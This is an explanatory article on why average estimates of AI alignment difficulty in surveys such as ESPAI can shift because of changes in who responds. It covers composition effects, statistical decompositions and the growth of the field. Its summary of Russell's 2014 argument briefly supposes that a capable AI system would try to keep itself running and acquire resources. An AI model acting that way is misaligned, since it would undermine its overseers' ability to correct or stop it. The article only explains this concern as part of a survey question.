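# How changes in who works on AI alignment shift average estimates of its difficulty

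## What do surveys of alignment difficulty measure, and whom do they ask?

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out their goals line by line, so a system that behaved well in training may behave quite differently in a situation its developers never thought to include. If alignment is easy, ordinary engineering will probably solve it as systems improve, but if it is very hard, companies may build systems capable of enormous damage before anyone knows how to control them.

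Much of the worry about alignment concerns systems that do not exist yet, so nobody can measure its difficulty directly. Researchers can instead ask people who know the subject. A *difficulty estimate* is one person's answer, which may be a rating (such as "harder than most problems in AI") or a probability (such as a 20% chance of failure). An *aggregate estimate* is a mean, median or share computed from many people's difficulty estimates. Claims about what "AI researchers think" are usually based on aggregate estimates.

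The average estimate in surveys of alignment difficulty can change without anyone revising their opinion. Suppose the average probability of failure falls from 30% to 20% in two years. People close to the problem may have revised their estimates after seeing something encouraging, such as a training method that held up better than they feared. But the average could also have fallen because many newcomers with lower estimates joined the field, or because the organisers sent the second questionnaire to a different list. To interpret the change, we need to know what the organisers asked and who answered.

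### The one repeated question about difficulty

The longest-running source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace leads at the research project AI Impacts. It surveys people who have recently published at leading venues for AI research. AI Impacts counts 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The invitation list has changed between rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that the 2022 invitations went to a random half of the researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences; another survey team took the other half. In 2023 Grace's team added four more venues and wrote to every author whose email address it could find. It offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and the invitation described the topic only as the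 future of AI progress, so that people's views about risk would not affect whether they responded.

Most of the questionnaire is about when AI will reach various milestones. One block is about alignment, though the word does not appear in the questions. It opens with an argument that the computer scientist Stuart Russell published in 2014, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces the text that respondents see. Russell's concern is with machines that are very good at making decisions that achieve whatever objective they have. That objective may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. A capable enough system will also try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Russell adds that a system optimising a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, will often push the rest to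 extreme values. For example, a system told to maximise a factory's output, with no term in its objective for the river next door, will pollute the river as much as output requires. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

Three questions follow: whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and then the one that matters here, which is how hard respondents consider the problem "compared to other problems in AI".

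Of the 1,274 people who answered in 2023, 3% chose "much easier", 10% "easier", 30% "as hard", 36% "harder" and 21% "much harder".

Those five percentages can be summarized in several ways. The share who chose one of the two harder options is 57%, and the median answer is "harder". Scoring the options from 1 to 5 gives a mean of about 3.6, but this assumes without proof that the step from "as hard" to "harder" is the same size as the step from "harder" to "much harder". No single one of these is the correct summary. Over time, the median could stay at "harder" for years while the share and the mean both drift.

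The question is useful because it is only about difficulty. Respondents clearly distinguished difficulty from value, since 57% rated the problem harder than others in AI but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today. However, the question has some drawbacks.

The phrase "compared to other problems in AI" makes the rating relative, so it can change even if the difficulty of alignment does not. If researchers came to find the rest of AI much easier, someone whose view of alignment had not changed would have good reason to move from "as hard" to "harder". A fall in the rating could likewise mean that other problems had turned out harder than expected.

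The average also combines ratings from respondents who may interpret "this problem" differently. One may have in mind writing down human values, another stopping a capable system from protecting itself, and a third the chatbots in use when the survey was run, which Russell was not writing about in 2014.

Finally, the difficulty question has no option for people who reject the premise. About 5% of those who answered the importance question in 2023 (about 66 of 1,322) said that the problem described in the argument was not real, but only 48 fewer people answered the difficulty question. Even if all 48 missing answers came from sceptics, about 18 people still rated the difficulty of a problem they did not believe in, and it is unclear what "much easier" meant to them.

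### Why a probability of catastrophe is a different quantity

Most other surveys in this area ask how likely AI is to end in catastrophe, not how hard alignment is, but readers often treat the answers as estimates of difficulty. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, for example, covers a poll in which safety and strategy researchers gave probabilities on two questions, with medians of 20% and 30%.

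Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe depend on more than the difficulty of alignment. Such an estimate is roughly the product of three probabilities: that somebody builds a dangerously capable system in the period in question, that alignment is still unsolved when they do, and that catastrophe follows if it is. Two researchers who agree completely about alignment, and both put the second probability at 50%, can still give estimates that differ tenfold. Suppose the first thinks powerful AI is close (80%) and expects companies to release it whether or not they can control it, so puts the third probability at 50%. The first researcher's estimate is then 20%. If the second expects slower progress (40%) and trusts governments and companies to hold back a system they cannot control, so puts the third probability at only 10%, the second researcher's estimate is 2%.

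The same arithmetic applies to one person over time. A researcher who reads about a new safety law may lower the third number, and one who sees a startling new model may raise the first, though neither has learned anything about alignment. The three-part breakdown also leaves out catastrophes in which the AI does exactly what its user wants, such as designing a virus for a terrorist group.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. ESPAI has three versions of its extinction question and randomly assigns one to each respondent. In 2023, the version about "future AI advances" causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A second version specified that the cause was human inability to control advanced AI systems. This is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than the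 first event, but the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. No individual contradicted themselves, because each respondent saw only one version. Mentioning loss of control seems to have brought a particular scenario to mind and raised the estimates. The second version is the closest of the three to alignment, and comparing its average with an average for either of the others would be risky, even within the same survey.

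### Three populations called "the field"

People who write about "the field" and its opinions can mean at least three groups.

The largest group surveyed is authors at machine-learning conferences, whom ESPAI invites. They understand how AI systems work, but most of them work on something other than alignment. When Grace's team asked in 2023 how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% said "a great deal". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods treats that figure as a rough upper bound on the share of respondents who belong to the AI safety community. ESPAI averages therefore mostly reflect the views of informed outsiders, who have spent less time on the problem than alignment researchers but also have less of a stake in its being hard.

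A second, far smaller group works on alignment full time at AI companies, non-profits and universities. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) drew on answers from about 125 alignment researchers, less than a twentieth of ESPAI's 2023 total.

These two groups overlap less than one might expect. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* analyses papers at machine-learning venues and finds that only 150 of the 954 safety papers in 2026 were backed by a safety organisation or funder that it tracks. Most people publishing on safety at these venues therefore seem to be ordinary machine-learning researchers who have taken an interest in it. A lot of safety work also comes out as blog posts, reports and preprints rather than at these venues, so somebody could work on alignment for ten years and never receive an ESPAI invitation.

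The third group is invited leaders of safety organisations (directors, founders and senior researchers), who fill in a questionnaire at a closed meeting or at an organiser's personal request. There may be only a few dozen of them. They have probably thought harder about the problem than anyone else, but the organiser chose them all, and a different organiser would invite different people, which might change the average. AI Impacts gives this sort of concern as a reason for contacting every author it can reach, which means it doesn't have to judge who counts as an expert.

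*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, for which the organisers adapted ESPAI's question about extinction. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5% and the median was around 50%, compared with 16.2% and 5% in ESPAI's 2023 round. Much of the gap probably comes from who attended, since people who give up an evening to hear about AI risk are not a random sample. Attendance doesn't explain all of it, because the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges to tick where ESPAI has a blank to fill in, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

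### Frames, respondents and two ways of asking again

A survey's *sampling frame* is the list of people its organisers draw invitations from. For ESPAI in 2023, the frame began as roughly 21,800 names from the six venues' 2022 publications, and Grace's team found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Anyone missing from the list could not be counted, however relevant their opinion.

*Respondents* are the people on the list who answer. About 1,600 of the 2023 emails bounced, and 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working addresses replied, or 15%. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of respondents and nonrespondents, and found that people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents, so the respondents did not perfectly represent the list. Each average usually comes from an even smaller group, because the software shows most questions to a random subset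 of respondents to keep the questionnaire short. Only 1,274 people, for example, rated the difficulty of Russell's problem. Random selection does not bias the average, but the smaller sample makes it noisier.

One way to track how opinion changes is a *repeated cross-section*, which puts the same questions to a fresh set of respondents each time. ESPAI does this by inviting researchers who published at certain conferences the year before, so the pool of possible respondents changes from round to round. A researcher who published at ICML in 2021 and nowhere the year after could get an invitation in 2022 but not in 2023. A doctoral student whose first paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2022 could get one in 2023 but not before. Some people take part in more than one round, but the published averages for each year include everyone who answered that year.

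AI Impacts has kept its survey questions almost identical from round to round, and argues that it can therefore report changes over time accurately. This is right for the averages, since identical wording rules out rewording as a cause of any change. But it doesn't show whether individual researchers changed their minds or different people responded. When Grace and colleagues compare 2016 with 2022, they describe what researchers "seem to have become", which suggests that people changed their minds, but their data are two averages from two sets of respondents, six years apart.

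The alternative is a *panel*, in which organisers survey the same people each time. Suppose that in 2025 and again in 2026, the same 100 researchers estimate the probability of failure. The organisers can compare each person's two answers. If 20 went down, 5 went up and 75 stayed the same, any change in the average must come from the 25 people who changed their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has followed experts and other forecasters in this way since 2025. ESPAI's difficulty question has so far appeared only in repeated cross-sections.

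## How can the average move when nobody changes their mind?

Suppose a survey asks everyone who works on alignment how likely the problem is to go unsolved. In round 1 there are 300 established researchers, whose answers average 50%, and 100 newcomers from machine learning, whose answers average 20%. Before round 2, 400 more newcomers arrive with the same mix of views as the first 100. All 800 answer in round 2, and none of the original 400 change their answers. The mean still falls from 42.5% to 31.25%.

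The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. The whole fall is a *composition effect*, meaning that it comes from a change in who is counted. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011) warned economists in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts* against mistaking such shifts for changes in what individual forecasters expect. They were writing about the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey of inflation and growth predictions, whose respondents also change from round to round.

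### Splitting the change into two parts

The overall mean is a weighted average of the group means, and the weights are the groups' shares of the respondents:

> mean = (established share × established mean) + (newcomer share × newcomer mean)

The average estimate is 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 20 = 42.5 in round 1 and 0.375 × 50 + 0.625 × 20 = 31.25 in round 2.

The mean can therefore change in two ways. The group means can change, which gives the *within-group part*, or the shares can change, which gives the *composition part*. The standard way to separate them comes from Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, who published it in 1955. Kitagawa was working on death rates, where the same problem is common: a country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger country even if people of any given age are healthier there. Oaxaca and Sierminska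 (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the formula, which averages over the two populations. For two rounds of a survey it becomes:

> within-group part = for each group, (average of its two shares) × (change in its mean), added up
>
> composition part = for each group, (change in its share) × (average of its two means), added up

The two parts always add up to the whole change. A group with share p and mean m contributes p₁m₁ to the overall mean in round 1 and p₂m₂ in round 2. Multiplying out ½(p₁ + p₂)(m₂ − m₁) + ½(m₁ + m₂)(p₂ − p₁) gives p₂m₂ − p₁m₁, because the other terms cancel.

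In the invented survey, neither group's mean changed, so the within-group part is zero. The composition part is −0.375 × 50 + 0.375 × 20 = −11.25, which is the whole fall. With only two groups, one group's gain in share equals the other's loss, so the size of the composition part is the change in share (0.375) times the gap between their means (30 points).

Suppose instead that everybody becomes more worried between the rounds, so that the established mean rises from 50 to 55 and the newcomer mean from 20 to 25. The overall mean in round 2 is 0.375 × 55 + 0.625 × 25 = 36.25, which is still 6.25 points lower than in round 1. The within-group part of the change is +5 and the composition part is −11.25.

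Vaupel and Canudas-Romo's *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* covers the case where the average changes continuously. The yearly change due to composition is then the covariance between the groups' means and their growth rates, so composition moves the average towards the views of the fastest-growing groups. With two groups, the covariance is the product of the two shares, the gap in means and the gap in growth rates. If the number of newcomers were growing at a rate of 50% a year and the number of established researchers were flat, composition would at first lower the mean by about 0.75 × 0.25 × 30 × 0.5 = 2.8 points a year.

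### What happens to the interaction term

When both groups rise by the same 5 points, it makes no difference which round's shares and means go into the formula. Usually it does. Suppose that the established mean stays at 50 and the newcomer mean rises from 20 to 28. The overall mean in round 2 is again 36.25, so the total change is again −6.25, but there are several defensible ways to split it:

| Shares used for the within-group part | Means used for the composition part | Within-group | Composition | Interaction |
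|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Round 1 | +2 | −11.25 | +3 |
| Round 2 | Round 1 | +5 | −11.25 | none |
| Round 1 | Round 2 | +2 | −8.25 | none |
| Average | Average | +3.5 | −9.75 | none |

The interaction is the change in share times the change in mean, here 0.375 × 8 = 3. It arises because the group that grew is also the group whose mean rose, and nothing determines which of the two changes it should be attributed to. Kitagawa also had a three-part version that reports the interaction separately. The averaged version gives half of it to each of the other parts, and the two remaining options give all of it to one or the other. An analyst who reports a single figure for composition should probably say which method produced it or give the range, here −8.25 to −11.25.

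A more serious problem with this example is that the newcomer mean could rise from 20 to 28 without anyone changing their mind. If the first 100 newcomers still average 20 and the 400 who arrived later average 30, the mean for all 500 is 28. Every row of the table counts some of this rise as a within-group change, because the formula accounts only for shifts between the two groups, not for changes in who makes up the newcomers.

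Dividing respondents into finer groups helps, but analysts who want to account for many characteristics at once usually use the Oaxaca-Blinder method. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder developed it separately, and each published it in 1973 to study wage differences, such as the gap between men and women. To compare two rounds of a survey, analysts fit a regression for each round, an equation that predicts each person's answer from characteristics such as years in the field, type of employer and original discipline. They then split the change in the mean into an *explained* part, due to changes in respondents' average characteristics, and an *unexplained* part, due to changes in how those characteristics relate to the answers.

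Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the regression method gives exactly Kitagawa's figures when the outcome is a yes or no, every characteristic is a set of categories, and the analyst fits the equations by ordinary least squares. They conclude that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the regression method. It still has the practical advantage of needing only the shares and rates for each group, so an outsider can apply it to published tables without seeing individual answers.

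In studies of pay, people usually attribute the unexplained part to discrimination, but *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* notes that it also includes the effects of any differences in unobserved variables. In a survey on alignment, the unexplained part could similarly be mistaken for changed opinions alone. If the organisers never asked when each newcomer arrived, it would also include the difference between early and late newcomers.

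### Simpson's paradox and ordinary composition effects

When both groups rise by 5 points but the overall mean falls by 6.25, the result is an example of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association between two variables that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations. Here the variables are the survey round and the answer. Later answers are higher within each group but lower in the pooled data.

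The standard form of the paradox is *association reversal*. For two survey rounds, this means that no group's mean fell and the overall mean did not rise, or that no group's mean rose and the overall mean did not fall, with at least one of these changes different from zero. The case where nobody changes their mind and the mean drops by 11.25 also counts, since no group's mean fell. The entry's separate name for this case is Yule's association paradox, in which an association appears in the whole population but in none of its subpopulations.

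A composition effect doesn't have to produce any of this. It is a quantity, and it is present whenever shares shift between groups with different means. Simpson's paradox is a pattern that appears only when the quantity is large enough to cancel or outweigh the within-group part. Suppose both groups rise by 5 points but the number of newcomers grows only from 100 to 150. The newcomers' share goes from 25% to a third, the composition part is −2.5, and the overall mean rises from 42.5 to 45. Composition has hidden half of the rise, but the direction is right. (The rise of 2.5 still lies outside the range of the group changes, both of which were 5. The entry calls this weaker oddity the amalgamation paradox.)

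The change in the mix of researchers cancels out the rise within groups when the newcomers' share grows by 5/30, or about 17 percentage points, from 25% to about 42%. With 300 established researchers, the overall mean still rises slightly if there are 214 newcomers but falls if there are 215.

A reversal can't happen if each group's share is the same in both rounds. It also can't happen if every group's mean in round 2 is above every group's mean in round 1, or if every one is below. The overall mean always lies between the lowest and highest group means, so in this second case it must move in the same direction as the group means, whatever the shares do. The invented survey doesn't meet the second condition, because the newcomers' mean of 25 in round 2 is below the established researchers' mean of 50 in round 1.

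Reversals happen in real data. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger proportion of confirmed cases died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the proportion was higher in China. The difference in the totals must have come from the ages of the people diagnosed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman suggesting that reversals occur in less than about 3% of randomly generated tables, but adds that the figure is only as useful as its sampling assumptions. Those assumptions don't fit this problem very well, because a field in which one group has grown fivefold and differs from the rest by 30 points is not a random draw.

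### Changing field without changing one's mind

Group means can also change when people move between groups, even if nobody joins or leaves the survey. Suppose four machine-learning researchers give probabilities of 10%, 10%, 10% and 30%, and two alignment researchers each give 50%. The group means are 15% and 50%. Then the person who answered 30% takes a job in alignment and keeps the same view. The machine-learning mean falls to 10% because the group has lost its most worried member. The alignment mean falls to 43.3% because its new member is less worried than the other two. Both groups now look more optimistic, although all six people gave the same answers and the overall mean is still 26.7%.

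Moving one person between groups shifts both averages in the same direction whenever that person's answer lies between the two. Statisticians call this the *Will Rogers phenomenon*, after a joke attributed to the American comedian Will Rogers, in which migrants from Oklahoma to California raise the average intelligence of both states. The name comes from a study of lung cancer. *The Will Rogers phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) compared patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher for the 1977 patients in each of the three main stages of the disease. But many new kinds of scan had found small spreads of cancer in these patients that doctors would once have missed, which moved many of them from a "good" stage to a "bad" one. They were sicker than the patients they left and healthier than those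 they joined, so survival rose in both stages without any individual outcome changing. When patients were grouped by their symptoms, which better scans could not alter, the two cohorts had similar survival rates.

For the six researchers, Kitagawa's formula gives a within-group part of −5.7 and a composition part of +5.7. These correctly sum to zero, but a reader who took the within-group part to mean changed opinions would wrongly conclude that both fields had become more optimistic.

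One protection against this effect is to look at the average for all groups combined. According to *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, survival figures for lung-cancer surgery are vulnerable to the effect when broken down by stage, but figures for the whole cohort are not. For alignment surveys, this protection works only if the survey covers both fields. A survey that invited only alignment researchers would record a fall from 50% to 43.3%, with no combined average to compare it with. The effect probably matters more in alignment than in most subjects, because a machine-learning researcher can become an "alignment researcher" by changing teams, or just by describing the same work differently.

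### Medians and threshold shares

The average discussed so far is the mean. Surveys about AI risk often lead with the median instead, or with a statement such as "most researchers put the risk above 10%", and these respond quite differently when the makeup of the group changes.

The median depends on how the answers are spread, so suppose that a third of the established researchers answer 20%, a third 50% and a third 80%. Among newcomers, 60% answer 5%, 20% answer 20%, and the remaining 20% answer 65%. The group means are still 50% and 20%.

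| | Round 1 | Round 2, no views change | Round 2, everyone up 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 42.5% | 31.25% | 36.25% |
| Median | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| Share above 10% | 85% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The median drops 30 points when no views change, nearly three times as far as the mean. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. Adding 400 people, most of them at the low end, moves the middle from 50% to 20%, because nobody gave an answer in between. With 150 newcomers in round 2 instead of 500, the mean would fall to 40% but the median would stay at 50%. A median can therefore stay the same for years and then fall a long way in one round. Real answers are more spread out than these, which should soften the jumps but won't eliminate them, because people tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability.

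The overall median also can't be calculated from the group medians alone. In round 1 the group medians are 50% and 5%, and weighting them by the groups' shares gives 38.75%, while the overall median is 50%. An analyst therefore needs the individual answers to split a change in the median. One method is to reweight the round 2 answers, counting each established researcher's answer more and each newcomer's less until the groups have their round 1 shares again, and then take the median. When everyone has gone up by 5 points, the reweighted median is 55%, so the change from 50% to 25% splits into +5 points from changed views and −30 points from composition. *Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition* (Jann, 2024) describes a software command that decomposes statistics other than the mean and can apply reweighting.

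Kitagawa's formula applies exactly to the share of people whose answer is above 10%, because that share is the mean of scores that are 1 for each person above 10% and 0 for everyone else. All of the established researchers and 40% of the newcomers are above 10%, a gap of 60 percentage points, so the composition part is 0.375 × 60, a fall of 22.5 percentage points.

A threshold share is a poor measure of changes of view. A change of view affects it only if it takes someone across the line, and a tiny step across counts as much as a huge one. In the last column of the table, everyone's answer has risen by 5 points, but the share above 10% is the same because the newcomers who used to answer 5% now answer exactly 10%. If everyone had gone up by 6 points, the share would have jumped to 100%.

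### Stayers, entrants and leavers

When people are sorted by background, the membership of each group may still have changed between rounds. The alternative is to sort them by which rounds they answered. *Stayers* answered both, *entrants* only the second, and *leavers* only the first.

Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, worked out the arithmetic for a different problem: how much of a country's growth in productivity comes from existing firms improving, and how much from new firms opening and old ones closing. For a survey that counts every answer equally, the derivation takes three lines. Start with each round's mean, written as the stayers' mean plus a correction for everybody else:

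> round 1 mean = stayers in round 1 + leaver share × (leavers − stayers in round 1)
>
> round 2 mean = stayers in round 2 + entrant share × (entrants − stayers in round 2)

Subtracting the top line from the bottom one gives:

> change in mean = stayers' change + entrant share × (entrants − stayers in round 2) − leaver share × (leavers − stayers in round 1)

The leaver share is the fraction of people in round 1 who left before round 2, and the entrant share is the fraction of people in round 2 who were not in round 1. The leavers' term has a minus sign because losing people with high estimates lowers the mean.

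Splitting the change in the mean into the stayers' change and the effect of entrants distinguishes two cases that a repeated cross-section cannot. In both, 400 people answer in round 1 with a mean of 42.5, all 400 stay, another 400 join, and the mean in round 2 is 36.25. If each stayer became more worried by 5 points, the stayers' mean rises from 42.5 to 47.5 and the entrants average 25. The overall change is +5 + 0.5 × (25 − 47.5), or +5 − 11.25. If nobody changed their mind and the entrants average 30, the overall change is 0 + 0.5 × (30 − 42.5), or −6.25. Without a record of who answered, an organiser would see 42.5 and 36.25 in both cases. A machine-learning researcher who takes an alignment job between rounds is still a stayer, so moving between fields doesn't affect the result.

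The formula compares entrants with stayers in round 2 and leavers with stayers in round 1. Melitz and Polanec's main argument is that the comparison has to be with people in the same round. Two older methods, one by Griliches and Regev and the other by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, compare both entrants and leavers with a single fixed reference level. Suppose every researcher's estimate rises from 30% to 40% between rounds, and half of the researchers are replaced by newcomers who think like everyone else. The turnover doesn't affect the mean, which would have reached 40% anyway. Yet the Foster method compares the entrants with the 30% average of round 1, so it would attribute 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, half of the rise, to them.

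The difference between the methods can be large. Labour productivity in Slovenian manufacturing grew by about 50 points between 1995 and 2000, on the logarithmic scale that Melitz and Polanec use. New firms contributed 9.9 of those points under the Foster method but −2.25 under Melitz and Polanec's, because in every year they studied, new firms were on average less productive than surviving ones. The surviving firms' contribution is 34.5 points under the Foster method and 44.9 under Melitz and Polanec's. For alignment surveys, the equivalent mistake would be to compare this year's newcomers with the field's average from several years ago, which would mix the newcomers' distinctive views with whatever everyone learned in the meantime.

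In the arithmetic, someone who skips a round counts as a leaver, and as an entrant when they come back. These gaps can matter as much as real arrivals and departures. More than 130 forecasters have taken part in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, and Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, found that over half of them do not take part regularly. Averaging whoever responds can make the combined forecast jump when the economic outlook hasn't changed. It can also change how uncertain the group appears, because someone with an extreme forecast may answer in one quarter and not in the next.

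The stayers' change is itself an average. Clements (2021), in *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, also reports a warning from Engelberg and colleagues that a shift in the average of a fixed panel may conceal disagreement about even the direction of change. If the stayers' average change is zero, it could be that no one moved, or that half went up by 10 points and half went down by 10.

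### A quick bound on composition

Readers often have two published means and only a rough idea of how the respondents changed. They can still check how much of the difference composition could explain, because a change in composition can move the mean by no more than the change in shares times the gap between the groups' means.

For two groups, this follows from the shortcut for the composition part. If the gap differed between the two rounds, using the larger gap ensures that the limit still holds. For more than two groups, the limit is the total share gained by the groups that grew, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest group means. The extreme case is that all of this share moves from the group with the highest mean to the group with the lowest. Suppose three groups go from 60%, 30% and 10% of respondents to 50%, 30% and 20%, and their means all lie between 10 and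 50. Ten percentage points of share have moved, so composition accounts for at most 0.1 × 40 = 4 points of any change in the mean.

The check also works backwards. If the mean has fallen by 10 points and the groups differ by 25, composition can explain the whole fall only if at least 40 percentage points of share have moved. If the groups' shares barely changed, most of the fall must come from changed views or from a shift in some characteristic that the grouping misses.

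Entrants can likewise move the mean by at most their share of respondents times the gap between their average estimate and the stayers'. Clements counted an average of 39.3 respondents per quarter in the American survey of forecasters between 1991 and 2014, of whom about 1.4, or 3.6%, were first-time joiners. If those joiners' inflation forecasts were a percentage point away from everyone else's, the mean would move by less than 0.04 points. In a field that doubles in size between rounds, half the respondents can be entrants, and a gap of 20 points would then move the mean by 10.

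The bound does not hold for medians. In the invented survey, the group medians are 45 points apart and the shares shift by 0.375, which would give a limit of about 17 points, but the median fell by 30. For a mean probability, the bound is useful even when the gap between the groups is unknown. Two groups' mean probabilities cannot differ by more than 100 points, so if the shares have shifted by only 0.03, the change in composition cannot have moved the mean by more than 3 points.

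## Who has joined the field, and how fast?

How far newcomers can shift the average estimate of alignment's difficulty depends on their share of the respondents, and so on how many of today's alignment researchers are new. Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, but there are a few separate counts of staff at safety organisations, papers at conferences, safety employees at AI companies and participants in training programmes. Nearly all of these counts cover "AI safety", which is broader than alignment and includes work such as stopping people from misusing a chatbot.

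### Staff at safety organisations

In the most widely used headcount, Stephen McAleese estimates that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 600 in 2025 (two half-time researchers count as one). Including policy, governance and advocacy, the totals are about 400 and 1,100. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the training programme MATS, cited McAleese's work in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, for a growth rate of about 25% a year. That is close to the 26% a year implied by the technical headcount doubling in three years.

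McAleese listed every safety organisation that turned up in a search, including about 70 technical ones in 2025. The staff numbers come from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and McAleese calls the final figure for each organisation an intuitive guess.

The growth rate is less certain than the two totals make it look. McAleese made the 2022 estimate from a shorter list, so some of the increase comes from more thorough counting. The 2025 version also assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. Only about 240 of the roughly 600 people on the 2025 list work at organisations founded in 2023 or later. Applying the same assumption to 2022 therefore gives about 400 technical researchers instead of 300, and growth since then of about half instead of a doubling. This probably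 understates the growth, because it ignores any expansion of existing teams.

The count also leaves out many people, including academics who work on safety without calling it that, researchers who split their time between safety and something else, and several Chinese groups. It can even undercount the groups it lists. The entry for the Center for Human-Compatible AI is 10 people, but a researcher there put the number at about 18.

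### What doubling means for the share of newcomers

If the field grew from 300 to 600 people and nobody left, half of the people in it in 2025 were new. If some people left, the share was higher, because each of them had to be replaced for the total to reach 600.

| Share of the original 300 leaving each year | Still there after three years | Newcomers among the 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 50% |
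| 10% | 219 | 64% |
| 20% | 154 | 74% |
| 30% | 103 | 83% |

The newcomers' share of the field is 1 − (fraction of the original researchers who stayed ÷ growth factor). In the previous section, a 20-point gap between newcomers and stayers moved the mean by 10 points. If a fifth of the original researchers left each year, the same gap would move it by about 15.

Nobody has published an exit rate for alignment, but there is a good one for computer science as a whole. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tracked everyone who posted a computer-science preprint on the main preprint server in 2021 or 2025. The number of authors nearly doubled, from about 156,000 to 309,000, which is close to the growth in McAleese's totals. But 56% of the 2021 authors posted nothing in 2025. First-time authors made up 66% of the 2025 total, and people returning after a gap made up another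 12%. If each year's authors had been surveyed, 78% of those in the second survey would therefore not have been in the first, compared with 50% if the field had doubled and nobody had left.

This is probably an upper limit for alignment. Going a year without posting a preprint is a much weaker sign of leaving than quitting a job, and many computer-science authors are students who write only one paper.

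The same data show the composition effect that the previous section illustrated with invented numbers. Li and colleagues divided each paper equally among its authors and found that people active in both 2021 and 2025 raised their average output by 41%, from 0.70 to 0.99 papers a year. But new authors averaged only 0.33, so the average for all authors barely moved (the paper's figures imply 0.50 in 2021 and 0.49 in 2025).

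### Papers at machine-learning conferences

Counts of conference papers cover a longer period than headcounts and don't depend on finding the right organisations. The classification that supplied the earlier figure for organisation-backed papers covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three largest machine-learning conferences. Its compilers used a language model to sort each paper, by title and abstract, into one of a few classes, such as AI safety, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used much the same method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including conferences on language processing and AI ethics.

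| Year | Safety papers at the three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers at Silva's ten | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | | |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | | |

The two series agree closely, including on the jump between 2023 and 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because both teams used DeepSeek models and similar definitions of safety.

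Counts of safety papers depend heavily on how each team defines safety, so counts from different teams can't be compared year by year to measure growth. Silva's first pass marked 3,172 papers as safety, and a second, more careful reading dropped almost a third of them. When a model from another developer repeated the second reading on a sample, the two readings agreed 85% of the time on whether safety was central to a paper. Most papers pass that test, so much of this agreement would happen by chance, and the chance-corrected score was only 0.46 (1 would be perfect). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of co-authorship, uses a wider definition of safety that includes robustness and explainability.

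Safety papers are also not necessarily about alignment in the sense that Russell's argument raises. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of Silva's safety papers. Only 14 papers out of 2,182 are about scheming and deception, the topic closest to a system that protects itself from its operators.

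Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese's count of technical staff doubled, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose about fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. The conferences grew by a factor of two and a half, so safety's share of papers rose sixfold. Most of the remaining growth seems to come from researchers outside the organisations on McAleese's list. To identify each paper's backers, the compilers searched its full text for a curated list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders, then had a language model confirm each match. They found at least one backer for 5 of 9 papers in 2019 and for 150 of 954 in 2026.

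Nine papers are too few to say much about 2019. Of the 2,300 papers the compilers could check, about 600 had a backer on their list of funders and institutes, which puts the share at about a third outside 2026, against a sixth in 2026. The compilers think they missed around 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain that gap. A larger worry is that papers backed by new funders or institutes missing from the list look like outsiders' work.

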